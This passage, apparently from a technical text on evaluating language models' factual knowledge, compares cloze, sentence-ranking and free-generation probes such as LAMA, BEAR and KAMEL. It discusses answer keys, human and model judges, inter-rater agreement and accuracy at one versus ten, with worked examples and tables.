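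Tuning also doesn't always raise the score. BioLAMA, another medical probe, has even fewer single-token answers (2.2 percent). On its Wikidata facts, the model Bio-LM scored 12.0 percent at rank one by filling masks and only 4.3 percent with Contrastive-Probe. The tuned version must have missed many facts that the untuned one could complete. Contrastive-Probe is a reasonable way to compare medical models under one procedure, but its score reflects both the model and the tuning, so it shouldn't replace the original model's score where both can be measured.

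### BEAR: choosing among whole sentences

BEAR does not change the model's weights. Wiland and colleagues write each answer option as a full statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and count the item as correct if the model gives the true statement the highest score.

For a left-to-right model, the score is the log probability of the sentence. This is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the text before it. A masked model does not provide this probability. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities when each is masked in turn and predicted from the rest of the sentence.

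The original version is too generous to long words. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and "so" is easy to predict when the other two pieces are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore also mask the later pieces of the same word, and BEAR uses their version:

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{w=1}^{|S|} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P\big(s_{w,t} \mid S_{\setminus s_{w,t' \ge t}}\big)$$

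Here $s_{w,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $w$-th word in sentence $S$. The model predicts it from the whole sentence except that token and any later tokens of the same word. For "souvenir", it predicts "so" with all three tokens masked, "uven" with "so" visible, and "ir" with "so" and "uven" visible.

The sum covers every token in the sentence. In a masked model, even the words that all the options share can affect the ranking, because the probability of "Uganda" depends on whether the sentence contains "Kampala" or "Thimphu". An option can therefore score higher by making the subject more probable. When Wiland and colleagues counted only the answer's tokens, accuracy dropped significantly. Averaging over tokens instead of summing also tended to lower it. The full sum is slow to compute, since a sentence of ten tokens with 60 options needs 600 predictions, while LAMA needs one.

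This design removes the single-token limit and lets researchers compare masked and left-to-right models directly. The data also avoid several of LAMA's faults. BEAR has 60 relations and 7,731 items, each item has one correct answer, and subjects whose names reveal the answer are left out. Within a relation, every answer is correct equally often, so always guessing the same answer does no better than guessing at random, which scores 4.7 percent. BERT-large scored 19.9 percent with the original three templates. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a model's predictions to its training data, takes its facts from BEAR, with an average of 31.7 answer options per fact.

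BEAR can't show whether a model would come up with the answer, because the tester supplies the correct name and the model only has to score it above the other options. A person who had never learned Uganda's capital might still pick Kampala from a list because it sounds more African than Thimphu or Buenos Aires. As with any list limited to one type of answer, the test also hides cases where the model would have given the wrong type. Kauf and Ivanova point out that sentence scores have another weakness, which is that a word with many synonyms has to share its probability with them, as "computer" does with "laptop". They expect the method to work best in tightly controlled comparisons, which BEAR's lists of names mostly are.

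A model's accuracy can also depend on whether it ranks statements or answers a question. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 left-to-right models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared showing a model the question with its options to having it score each option as a separate statement. Small models often did better with statements, while large ones did much better with questions. Accuracy on statements rose only slowly with model size.

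Scores from ranking statements can rise substantially with model size, however. On BEAR, the OPT models improve from 16.4 percent at 125 million parameters to 47.9 percent at 30 billion. Bondielli and colleagues averaged over tokens, which did worse than summing in BEAR, and their questions often require more than recalling a fact. Their warning against treating the two kinds of score as interchangeable still applies.

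### Writing the answer freely

KAMEL, by contrast, gives the model no answer options. Kalo and Fichtel built it for left-to-right models, with 234 relations from Wikidata and 200 test questions for each. Answers average 4.9 tokens, can be numbers, and can include up to ten names. Alternative labels, such as "USA" for "United States of America", also count as correct. Solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write its answer, with semicolons between the names.

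Accuracy at one doesn't suit a list of answers, so KAMEL uses precision and recall. The answer key lists five languages for Natalie Portman. If a model answers "English; Spanish; French; Italian", three of its four answers are correct, so precision is 75 percent. Recall is 60 percent because the model gave three of the five languages in the key. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is about 67 percent.

The best F1 score was 17.6 percent on KAMEL and 52.9 percent on LAMA's facts. Only 9 percent of KAMEL's questions have several answers, so those questions can't explain most of the gap. KAMEL also has longer answers, rarer subjects and many more relations, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

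Some of the failures come from the form of the answer. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of. It answered "marble", but the key had "Tuckahoe marble". The paper's method collects all the names that a knowledge base lists as answers to the relation and arranges them in a tree, where each branch adds a token. At every step, the model can choose only tokens that continue one of these names. With this restriction, it answered "Tuckahoe marble".

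The method raised the F1 score of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3 to 46.0 percent on El Hamdani and colleagues' own set of 19,137 questions, and from 8.7 to 32.0 percent on part of KAMEL. The researchers conclude that free generation underestimates what models know.

That is at least partly right, but the list also helps the model, as typed lists do in cloze probes. They tested this by replacing the lists for each relation with a single list of 3.6 million entities, which fixes the spelling of names but barely restricts the type of answer. Llama-3.1-70B then scored 35.8 percent, keeping only 3.5 points of its total gain of 13.7. The other 10.2 points came from narrowing the choice. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, most of the gain came from the general list, which raised its score from 20.8 to 29.1 percent, while the narrower lists added only 3.9 points. The gain from the general list is the better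 evidence of knowledge that free generation missed, since the models still had to find the answer among millions of names.

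## Who decides that an answer is correct?

An answer key lists only the answers that its makers thought of or found in a database, so when a model gives a good answer that isn't on the list, a scoring program marks it wrong. Petroni and colleagues printed BERT-large's top five answers for 33 randomly picked items, 23 from T-REx and ten from ConceptNet. The gold answer came first for nine items. The other 24 all fail at rank one, but BERT-large's first answers to them vary a lot in quality. The table shows nine of these failures, and its last column gives one reasonable set of judgements, not Petroni and colleagues' own.

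| Item | Gold answer (rank) | First answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English bulldog is a subclass of ___ | dog (3) | dogs | Acceptable: plural |
| Gordon Scholes is a member of the ___ political party | Labor (5) | Labour | Acceptable: other spelling |
| Sometimes virus causes ___ | infection (3) | disease | Acceptable: also true |
| Time is ___ | finite (below 5) | short | Debatable: different meaning |
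| The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___ | Philippines (2) | Manila | Debatable: city, not country |
| Pope Clement VII has the position of ___ | pope (3) | cardinal | Debatable: earlier office |
| Sodium sulfide consists of ___ | sodium (3) | water | Wrong |
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___ | Florence (2) | Rome | Wrong |
| Border TV is owned by ___ | ITV (2) | Sky | Wrong |

Even the easy cases are debatable. Scholes was an Australian politician, and the Australian party spells its name "Labor", while "Labour" is the British party. A judge checking whether the model connects Scholes with the right party could reject "Labour". For "Time is ___", many people would probably write "money", which is neither the gold answer nor in BERT-large's top five predictions.

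For sodium sulfide, BERT-large ranks "water" first, "sulfur" second and the gold answer, "sodium", third. "Water" is wrong, but "sulfur" is as true as "sodium", since the compound contains both elements. Accepting "sulfur" as correct would move the best rank from third to second, so the item would still fail at rank one. Petroni and colleagues' filter for other valid answers can't remove a valid answer that is missing from their data.

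Correct answers missing from the key seem to matter more for common sense than for named facts. In most of the nine ConceptNet failures, BERT-large's first answer is sensible, such as "swimming" for what a pond is for (the key has "fish"). Of the 15 T-REx failures, only about three have a clearly acceptable first answer: "dogs", "Labour" and India as a country with which Kenya has diplomatic relations. The sample is small, but one would expect this difference, because there are more right answers to what a pond is for than to where a person was born.

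### Repairs a program can make

A program can resolve some mismatches without a human judge by ignoring capital letters, reducing plurals to singulars and looking up spelling variants in a list. The tester also has to decide whether to add up the variants' probabilities. For Pope Clement VII, BERT-large gave "cardinal" about 9.1 percent, "Pope" 8.2 percent and "pope" 7.4 percent. If the program accepts both "Pope" and "pope" but ranks them separately, the best correct answer is second. Adding their probabilities gives 15.6 percent, which moves the correct answer to first.

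Adding probabilities can also help a wrong answer. For "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", BERT-large ranked "centre" and "center" above the gold answer, "midfielder". Together the two spellings received about 25 percent of the probability, compared with 9 percent for "midfielder". The tester should therefore choose the rule before looking at the results and apply it to every item.

Comparing letters fails to match words such as "French" and "France". Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, compiled dictionaries by hand that link nationalities to countries and religions to religious affiliations. They measured the share of facts BERT-large could supply when they kept only its most confident answers and required 90 percent of those to be correct. The dictionaries raised this share from 0 to 1 percent for citizenship and from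 0 to 2 percent for religion. A dictionary can't help when the template invites a different kind of word, as when a model completes "Albert Einstein is a ___ citizen" with "local".

### Checking items before the test

People can find many weak items before running a model. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built English and Chinese cloze items that test grammar, word meaning, factual knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, aiming for as few good answers per blank as possible. For the factual items, they started from existing questions, left out those with several answers, and turned the rest into statements.

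Three annotators then rated every blank on a four-point scale:

1. The gold answer is the only one.
2. It is among the top three answers.
3. It is among the top five.
4. It is none of these.

Shen and colleagues kept a blank only if all three annotators gave it a 1 or a 2, so one annotator who thought of three better answers could exclude it. "Time is ___" with the gold answer "finite" would probably have failed this check.

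The rule still admits items that have more than one good answer. In one of the grammar items, an airline is repainting its "international fleet of 285 ___". The gold answer is "planes", but "aircraft" fits just as well. An item rated 2 suits a test that accepts the gold answer anywhere in the top three, but if only the model's top answer counts, the model can fail the item with an answer that the annotators might have put first. A tester who plans to report accuracy at one should keep only the items that every annotator rated 1, or at least report the score on those items separately.

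Annotators can also overlook correct answers. They imagine words that could fill the blank, while a model ranks thousands of words, and its top answers may include a good one that no annotator considered. Finding these missed answers requires checking the model's output.

### One expert and 15 medical queries

Meng and colleagues asked a cell biologist with a PhD to rate PubMedBERT's ten highest-ranked answers to each of 15 queries from MedLAMA, their probe built from medical databases. A rating of 5 meant that the answer was perfect, a 4 that it was similar to the gold answer and might be acceptable, a 3 that it was related but not correct, and a 2 or 1 that it had little or no connection with the query.

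Thirteen of the 150 answers, or 8.7 percent, matched the key. The expert gave a 5 to another 20 answers that were not in the key, and Meng and colleagues report a total of 33 correct answers, or 22 percent. That total appears to include three answers that matched the key but that the expert rated only 3. Counting only the answers rated 5 gives 30, or 20 percent.

Meng and colleagues call these figures accuracy at ten, but they measure the share of listed answers that are correct, not the share of queries with a correct answer. A MedLAMA query can have up to ten gold answers, so the 13 matches could come from as few as two queries or as many as 13. Before the review, accuracy at ten on this sample could therefore have been anywhere from 13 to 87 percent. The rise from 8.7 to 22 percent can't be applied to PubMedBERT's published accuracy at ten of 24.3 percent, which counts queries.

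Some of the added answers clearly belong in the answer key. For "moexipril might treat ___", the database lists hypertension. PubMedBERT's top answer was "essential hypertension", the most common form of hypertension, and the expert accepted both.

Other additions are doubtful. In one query, the model must fill in what "refractory monomorphic post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder", a disease of the immune system, "may have". The key lists three findings, including "aggressive clinical course". The expert accepted that answer and six others that aren't in the key. All six are names of lymphoproliferative disorders, and one is the disorder in the query. If the expert rated all six as perfect, this query accounts for six of the 20 additions. The database relation is "disease may have finding", but the template omits the word "finding", so the expert may have judged whether the sentence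 was acceptable rather than whether it stated the intended relation.

The check is good evidence that the answer key is missing some valid answers. It gives only a rough idea of how many, because it used only 15 queries and one judge.

### Hidden controls

A judge can be too strict or too generous, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Lazar, Saret and colleagues (2021) found a way to measure both in *Filling the Gaps in Ancient Akkadian Texts*. Akkadian was a language of ancient Mesopotamia that died out around 100 CE, and many of the clay tablets on which it survives are damaged. Lazar and colleagues further trained a multilingual version of BERT on transcribed tablets to suggest the missing signs. Akkadian has no native speakers, so the judges were two of the paper's own authors, both professional Assyriologists.

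For each test, the researchers hid a passage whose text was known. They showed the judges five suggestions in random order: the model's top three predictions, the original text, and a distractor taken at random from elsewhere. If the model had predicted the original, they added its next prediction to make five. The judges marked each suggestion as plausible or implausible without knowing its source. Two fluent English speakers did the same with English translations of the tablets and predictions from an English BERT.

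The original text is correct by definition, so a judge who rejects it has been too strict, while one who accepts the distractor has probably been too generous. In both languages, the judges usually rejected the distractor, but they often rejected the original too. Lazar and colleagues conclude that the judges probably also rejected some good predictions. For gaps of one or two signs, the judges accepted on average at least one of the model's three suggestions. For gaps of three signs, they accepted about one suggestion for every two gaps.

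A tester can use the controls to correct the result. Let $a$ be the share of original answers that the judges accept, $f$ the share of distractors they accept, and $p$ the share of the model's answers they accept. If a share $t$ of the model's answers is really good, then

$$p = ta + (1-t)f \quad\text{and therefore}\quad t = \frac{p-f}{a-f}$$

Suppose the judges accept 80 percent of the originals, 5 percent of the distractors and 50 percent of the predictions. The estimated share of good predictions is then $(0.50 - 0.05)/(0.80 - 0.05)$, or 60 percent. This assumes that judges treat the model's good answers like the originals and its bad answers like the distractors. The assumption about bad answers is doubtful when the distractors are random, because a model's mistakes usually fit the sentence much better than random text does. A better distractor is a wrong answer of the right type, such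 as another city for a question about a birthplace.

### Facts that the database lacks

A human check can also lower a score. Veseli and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT could add new facts to Wikidata. Wikidata has no answer key for facts it lacks, so people had to look up each answer.

They chose seven relations and, for each, sampled 10,000 subjects that had no object in Wikidata. For every relation they used the version of BERT that had worked best on known facts, usually one they had trained further on Wikidata. They kept only predictions above a confidence threshold, set so that 90 percent of predictions above it were correct on known facts. From these they sampled 50 predictions per relation, or 350 in all.

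Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, rated each fact as true, plausible, unknown, implausible or false. They had to search the web, give a link and copy a passage that supported their rating. Anyone who chose "unknown" had to explain why. Veseli and colleagues counted both "true" and "plausible" as correct.

| Relation | True, with evidence | Plausible | Counted as correct |
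|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 52 | 38 | 90 |
| Native language | 48 | 34 | 82 |
| Language spoken | 46 | 36 | 82 |
| Headquarters | 34 | 48 | 82 |
| Language of a film | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| Developer | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Manufacturer | 20 | 2 | 22 |

Only citizenship reached the 90 percent that the threshold was meant to ensure. The workers found evidence against 72 percent of the predictions about manufacturers. A score on facts already in a database can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on facts outside it.

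Much of the remaining accuracy comes from counting plausible answers as correct. Across all seven relations, the workers counted 71 percent of the predictions as correct but found evidence for only 44 percent. A typical example is the native language of Marcus Adams, a Canadian football player. His Wikipedia page never mentions it, so a judge who accepts "English" is probably inferring it from his name and career. BERT may have reached the answer through similar associations, in which case the judge's approval adds little independent evidence. A report should give the two figures separately.

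### Measuring agreement between judges

With two judges, a tester can measure how much the ratings depend on who gives them. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but two judges who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge accepts an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

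Suppose two judges rate 100 answers. They both accept 60 and both reject 20, and each accepts ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80 percent. Each accepts 70 percent overall, so by chance both would accept $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49$ percent and both would reject $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9$ percent. That makes $p_e = 0.58$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

Now suppose that most of the answers are bad. The judges accept the same two answers and reject the same 78, and each again accepts ten that the other rejects. They still agree on 80 percent of the answers, but chance agreement is now about 79 percent, so kappa is only 0.05. Both judges consider most answers bad, but they rarely agree on which ones are good.

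In the Akkadian study, two judges independently made 150 ratings. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for Akkadian, which is high for a dead language, and 0.81 for English. But two judges with the same training can make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't replace controls.

Veseli and colleagues also rated all 350 facts themselves. They agreed with the workers on 69 percent of the facts when they used all five ratings, and on 94 percent when they used only the two groups, correct and incorrect. They don't report kappa, but if both sets of judges gave each rating at about the same rate, the overall shares of the ratings imply a kappa of about 0.55 for five ratings and 0.85 for two groups. The judges mostly agreed on whether to accept a fact, but agreed much less on how certain it was.

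### A protocol for checking answers

The problems in these studies suggest a procedure that even a small project can follow:

1. Write the criteria before reading any answers. Decide how to treat plurals, spellings, broader and narrower terms, and answers that are true but state a different relation. Give the judges the relation in full as well as the sentence.
2. Collect the highest-ranked answers of every model in the comparison, and of the frequency baseline. Merge duplicates and shuffle the list.
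3. Include the gold answers and some wrong answers of the right type as controls.
4. Don't tell the judges which model gave an answer, how highly it ranked it, or whether the answer is in the key.
5. Have at least two judges rate the answers separately, and report kappa. A third judge can settle disagreements.
6. Apply each judgement to every model that gave the answer, and publish the scores with both the old key and the new one.

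Pooling the answers makes scoring fairer. If a tester reviews only the BERT-large answers that were marked wrong and adds "wings" to the key for "Birds have ___", a second model that answers "beaks" still fails, although its answer is just as good. BERT-large's score would then rise partly because the tester reviewed only its answers.

The baseline also needs to be scored with the longer answer key, because accepting more answers makes guessing easier. If the judges accept broad answers such as "thing" or "animal", a program that always gives those answers will also score higher. Without a rescored baseline, part of the model's apparent improvement would come from the longer key.

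The judges should review answers that match the key as well as those that don't, because a review that can only turn failures into successes can only raise scores. Meng and colleagues' expert rated three gold answers as incorrect, which shows that keys can include wrong answers as well as omit correct ones.

### A hundred people as the key

A tester can ask many people to fill the same blank instead of judging a model's answers. Jacobs and colleagues used a collection made this way. It has 100 or more answers per sentence, and its creators validated them by hand. A cloze probability treats the people as interchangeable, so it can't distinguish a sentence on which everyone wavers between two words from one on which two groups each firmly prefer a different word.

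These norms replace a single gold answer with a list of human answers graded by how common they are. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", RoBERTa's first answer is "swarm". This is wrong if only the most common human answer, "hive", counts as correct, but right if any of the five most common answers counts. A tester could also give each answer credit equal to its cloze probability, so common answers get more credit.

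The norms also let us compare a model's strict score with the score people would get. Pythia-160M, a small left-to-right model, ranked the most common human answer first for 28 percent of the sentences. If the most common answer to a sentence is "hive" and 40 percent of people give it, a randomly chosen person has a 40 percent chance of passing the same test. The model's 28 percent should therefore be compared with the average cloze probability of the most common answers, not with 100 percent.

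Even 100 people miss many good answers. If one person in 100 would give a particular word, the chance that nobody in a sample of 100 gives it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. A model's answer may therefore be good even if it is absent from the norms, so a judge has to look at it.

Norms also record what people write, which may not be true. Many people would probably complete "The capital of Australia is ___" with "Sydney". Norms are a suitable answer key for testing whether a model's predictions resemble people's, and a reasonable one for testing common sense. To test facts, a tester needs evidence such as the links that Veseli and colleagues required.

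### Riddles from 62 communities

The largest recent check of this kind tests generative models, which write their answers freely, rather than masked models, which fill in a blank. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from 62 communities in 51 languages. Before the test, a second native speaker checked that each riddle was solvable and its answer correct. The researchers then collected 170,520 responses from 28 model configurations.

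One German riddle asks for the "name of the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 is 9 November, and the expected answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate"). A native speaker also accepted "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate"), but exact matching rejects it. Across the communities with human ratings, exact matching missed about 47 percent of the responses that the full review scored as correct.

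The review also changed the ranking, moving Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth to third place. Weaker models generally gained more in relative terms, so exact matching can exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. The effect is probably smaller in a cloze probe with single-word answers, where a model can't add "der Deutschen", but plurals and synonyms cause the same kind of error.

Pooling identical answers made the human work manageable. Native speakers rated each distinct answer to a riddle once, starting with the ten most frequent, and Nguyen and colleagues applied the rating to every model that had given that answer. The 68,067 ratings covered 100,769 responses. The ratings can also serve for later models. Together with automatic rules, they would cover about 80 percent of a leading model's responses, but only 2 to 13 percent of those from the smallest models, whose wrong answers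 are mostly unique.

In 19 communities, a second native speaker also rated some of the answers. Kappa was 0.80 for whether an answer was correct, but ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. When the judges also chose among 13 types of response, such as "hallucinated" or "right category, wrong entity", kappa was only 0.31, or 0.41 with credit for near agreement. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the types only to describe the responses.

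Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated most of the answers that people had not rated. They were not shown which model had written each answer, and a rating counted only if both agreed on it. Each agreed with the human judges about as well as the human judges agreed with each other. But they rejected 25 to 29 percent of the answers that people had marked as valid but different from the key, compared with about 5 percent of those marked as correct. They were also too lenient with the strongest models, and jointly accepted 9 percent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. Automatic judges are therefore least reliable on valid answers that the key lacks, which are the main reason for a review. They are more useful for choosing which answers people should review. Human judges disagreed about correctness on 27 percent of the answers on which the two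 models disagreed, about eight times as often as on the rest.

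## Why is accuracy at ten reported beside accuracy at one?

Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's first answer was correct for 32.3 percent of LAMA's T-REx facts. The correct answer was in its top ten for around 60 percent of the facts, and in its top hundred for 80 percent.

Judged by accuracy at one alone, BERT appears to lack most of these facts, while accuracy at ten alone suggests that it has most of them. Together, the two figures show that for about 28 percent of the facts, the gold answer ranked second to tenth among some 21,000 candidates. These make up roughly two in five of the facts that BERT failed at rank one. Another 20 percent of the answers ranked below the top hundred, too low for any ordinary lenient scoring rule to count them as correct.

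Most of the gain in accuracy comes by the tenth place. Each place from second to tenth adds about 3 points on average, compared with about 0.2 for each place from eleventh to hundredth.

### BERT-large and DrQA

The choice of cut-off matters even more on the 305 SQuAD items, where Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with DrQA, which searches Wikipedia for its answers. The item counts below are calculated from the percentages.

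| System | Accuracy at one | Accuracy at ten |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 17.4% (53 items) | 57.1% (174 items) |
| DrQA | 37.5% (114 items) | 63.5% (194 items) |
| Gap | 20.1 points | 6.4 points |

DrQA, which can look things up, is more than twice as accurate as BERT-large at rank one. At rank ten, BERT-large is almost as accurate as DrQA without consulting any text, and Petroni and colleagues call the remaining gap "remarkably small". Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. DrQA is much better at putting the right answer first, which is what matters to someone who asks a question and gets one reply.

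The gap at ten is also less certain. With 305 items, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance could account for much of the 6-point gap at ten, but not for the 20-point gap at one. DrQA may gain less from a longer list because an answer that is missing from the articles it retrieves can't appear at any rank. And a correct answer is more likely to appear by luck in a list of ten.

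### Answers that just miss first place

Suppose a blank has five equally good answers and the answer key lists only one. A model that ranks those five above all other words, but in random order, will put the listed answer first only 20 percent of the time, though it will always have it in its top ten. In LAMA, a correct first answer can still be counted as wrong if it is missing from the data.

For "Joe Cocker is represented by music label ___", BERT-large ranked EMI first and the gold answer, Capitol, fourth. EMI owned Capitol for most of Cocker's career, so EMI is probably a reasonable answer, though accuracy at one counts it as wrong. Accuracy at ten counts the item as correct without anyone having to judge whether EMI is acceptable. But it would also count the item as correct if the three labels ranked above Capitol had nothing to do with Cocker.

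An awkward template can also lower the rank of a known answer. "Hamburg Airport is named after ___" sounds like a question about a person, and BERT-large ranked Hess, Hermann and Schmidt above the gold answer, Hamburg, which came fourth. All four had probabilities of at most 0.1 percent, so the three names were ahead by very little. Counting Hamburg as correct at ten isn't strong evidence of knowledge either, since the word is already in the prompt.

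Petroni and colleagues measured how much the rank of a correct answer depends on the surrounding sentence. They took up to 100 facts per relation, found ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact, and masked the object in every one. BERT's rank for the correct object varied less than that of most other models and was close to the top on average. An answer whose rank shifts by a few places near the top will often miss first place but stay in the top ten. The result may overstate BERT's performance, though, because many of these sentences were probably in its training data.

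A longer list of predictions doesn't help when the template is very bad. In Gao and Langlais's restaurant example, the model ranked "seafood" 146th for the template "shrimp is a kind of ___".

### Programs that use the rest of the list

Another reason to look below first place, according to Petroni and colleagues, is that a later program could use a correct answer that the model ranks "high enough". In *LSBert*, Qiang and colleagues (2020) built such a program to replace difficult words with simpler ones. It masks the difficult word, gives BERT the original sentence beside the masked one, and takes BERT's top ten words as candidates, leaving out other forms of the same word. For "perched" in "the cat perched on the mat", the first three candidates are "sat", "seated" and "hopped".

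The program then ranks the candidates again. According to *Lexical Simplification Benchmarks for English, Portuguese, and Spanish* (2022), this step uses five features: BERT's own order, word frequency, similarity in meaning, a database of paraphrases and a score for how well the word fits the sentence. Because the order can change, it matters more for this use whether the ten candidates include a good simple word than whether BERT ranks that word first.

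The second step has to work, however. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tests several ways to reorder the answers that a T5 model generates for factual questions. T5 writes its answers out, so this isn't a cloze probe, but the scores have the same meaning. Four of the results, in percent, are:

| Method | Accuracy at one | At two | At three |
|---|---|---|---|
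| Original order | 9.3 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Logistic regression on text and graph features | 9.6 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B sorts the answers | 8.2 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Mistral sorts the answers | 1.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |

A perfect sorter could have reached at least 13.2 percent accuracy at rank one, because the correct answer was already in the top three that often. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, moved some correct answers up into the top three but hardly improved accuracy at rank one. Mistral did much worse than leaving the list alone. Accuracy at ten is the most that a program can achieve by choosing among the ten answers, and an actual program may fall far short of it.

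### An expert with ten suggestions

People can also choose from the list, and *Logion* (Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) tests how much it helps them. The researchers trained a BERT model on about 70 million words of premodern Greek, partly to suggest text for gaps in damaged manuscripts. They then hid 48 passages of three to ten characters, always whole words, in works by the Byzantine author Michael Psellus. The expert taking the test was Johannes Haubold, a co-author of the paper who had already corrected Psellus's text by traditional methods.

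Haubold had an average of 234 words of context per gap, the title of the work and a searchable collection of Greek literature that excluded the source text. He wrote down his own answer before seeing the model's ten best suggestions with their probabilities, then either kept his answer or changed it. Only an exact match with the original counted as correct. The 48 gaps took him seven hours, which is fast for this kind of work.

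| Answer | Correct gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first suggestion | 28 | 58.3% |
| Expert alone | 31 | 64.6% |
| Either of the model's first two suggestions | 34 | 70.8% |
| Expert after seeing ten suggestions | 36 | 75.0% |
| Any of the model's ten suggestions | 41 | 85.4% |

Haubold, the expert, could learn from the model's ten suggestions for each gap even though its accuracy at one was slightly lower than his. He was wrong about 17 of the 48 gaps at first. The suggestions missed the original text for only seven of the 48, so they must have included it for at least ten of the 17 he got wrong. His score rose by five after he saw the suggestions.

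He also rejected the correct suggestion at least five times, since the original text was on the list for 41 gaps and he ended with 36 right. Cowen-Breen and colleagues "consider top-10 accuracy a good measure of success" because the suggestions should inspire the philologist rather than replace him. Top-10 accuracy is a good measure of the list, but the figure to quote for what the expert and the model achieve together is 75.0 percent.

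The study is small, with one expert and a net change of five gaps. Haubold also looked at each gap a second time when he received the suggestions, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. A control group of gaps that he reconsidered without suggestions would have separated the two effects.

Later work on damaged texts keeps the same division of labour. Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, want models to propose and rank candidates that experts can "evaluate, refine, or reject". McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026), in *Apollo Restore*, report accuracy at one and at twenty for a 24-billion-parameter model that generates the missing Greek text. Given the length of the gap, the model scored 60.3 percent at one and 80.6 percent at twenty for gaps of up to ten characters in everyday papyri such as receipts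 and letters.

Those scores depend heavily on easy gaps, since about 69 percent of the test gaps are only one to three characters long. When McGovern and colleagues weighted every length from one to twenty characters equally, top-1 accuracy fell to 43.2 percent and top-20 accuracy to 63.2 percent, so counting more guesses doesn't correct for the easy gaps.

They also looked at real gaps, where the original text is unknown and the answer key is a modern editor's reconstruction. In a philosophical papyrus from Herculaneum, the model's first suggestion means "we are by nature diverse", and its second matches the editor's version, "to do as is in our nature". Scholars found the first suggestion plausible too, so counting it as a plain failure would be harsh.

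In a timed experiment, specialists restored texts with and without the model. They saved an average of 1.3 minutes per text with it, but were faster on only 11 of the 20. They also found several published restorations that they had missed without it. A good shortlist seems to help, though the benefit is much smaller than the difference between accuracy at one and at twenty.

### Scores on masked running text

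Developers of new masked language models also report accuracy at several cut-offs. In *Clinical ModernBERT*, Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) trained ModernBERT further on medical abstracts, hospital notes and descriptions of medical codes. They used accuracy at one, five, ten and 25, together with the training loss, to decide which saved version of the model to keep. The table also includes two versions they trained differently. All scores are in percent.

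| Version | At one | At five | At ten | At 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical ModernBERT | 63.3 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| Trained with 15 percent masking | 58.2 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| Trained without extra masking of medical terms | 48.8 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 58.8 |

Lee and colleagues take accuracy at one as a sign of precision and accuracy at 25 as a sign of "broader lexical recall". In the last row, the model without the extra masking of medical terms is 14 points worse at one and 29 points worse at 25. Its correct tokens are often outside the top 25, which accuracy at one alone would not show. In the DrQA comparison, by contrast, the longer list narrowed the gap. Comparing the three versions here is fair only if they all filled the same blanks, because a different masking rule can also select easier or harder words for the test.

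Clinical ModernBERT's 63.3 percent and BERT-large's 32.3 percent on T-REx come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that Clinical ModernBERT stores twice as many facts. In masked running text, the blanks are tokens in ordinary documents, and many are easy to restore from grammar, the visible part of a split word or a repetition nearby. Every T-REx blank in LAMA is the object of a fact, and the template gives little context besides the subject.

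Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of blank. Cowen-Breen and colleagues report that their Greek model restored single masked tokens in running text with 84.4 percent accuracy at one and 95.2 percent at five, but reached only 58.3 percent at one on the gaps in Psellus. They warn against comparing such token scores between models that split words differently. A model that cuts words into many pieces often has to restore only a small piece, with the rest of the word visible.

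McCarthy (2026) avoids that problem in *LAMB* by masking whole words and requiring every piece of each word to be right. LAMB is a Latin model with ModernBERT's design. McCarthy compared it with other models on all kinds of words in one collection of Latin texts and on names of people, places and groups in another. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | All words, at one | All words, at five | Names, at one | Names, at five |
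|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 42.2 | 61.4 | 17.9 | 28.1 |
| CommaLat | 32.8 | 52.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| LatinBERT | 29.6 | 49.9 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| XLM-R-large | 17.1 | 30.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

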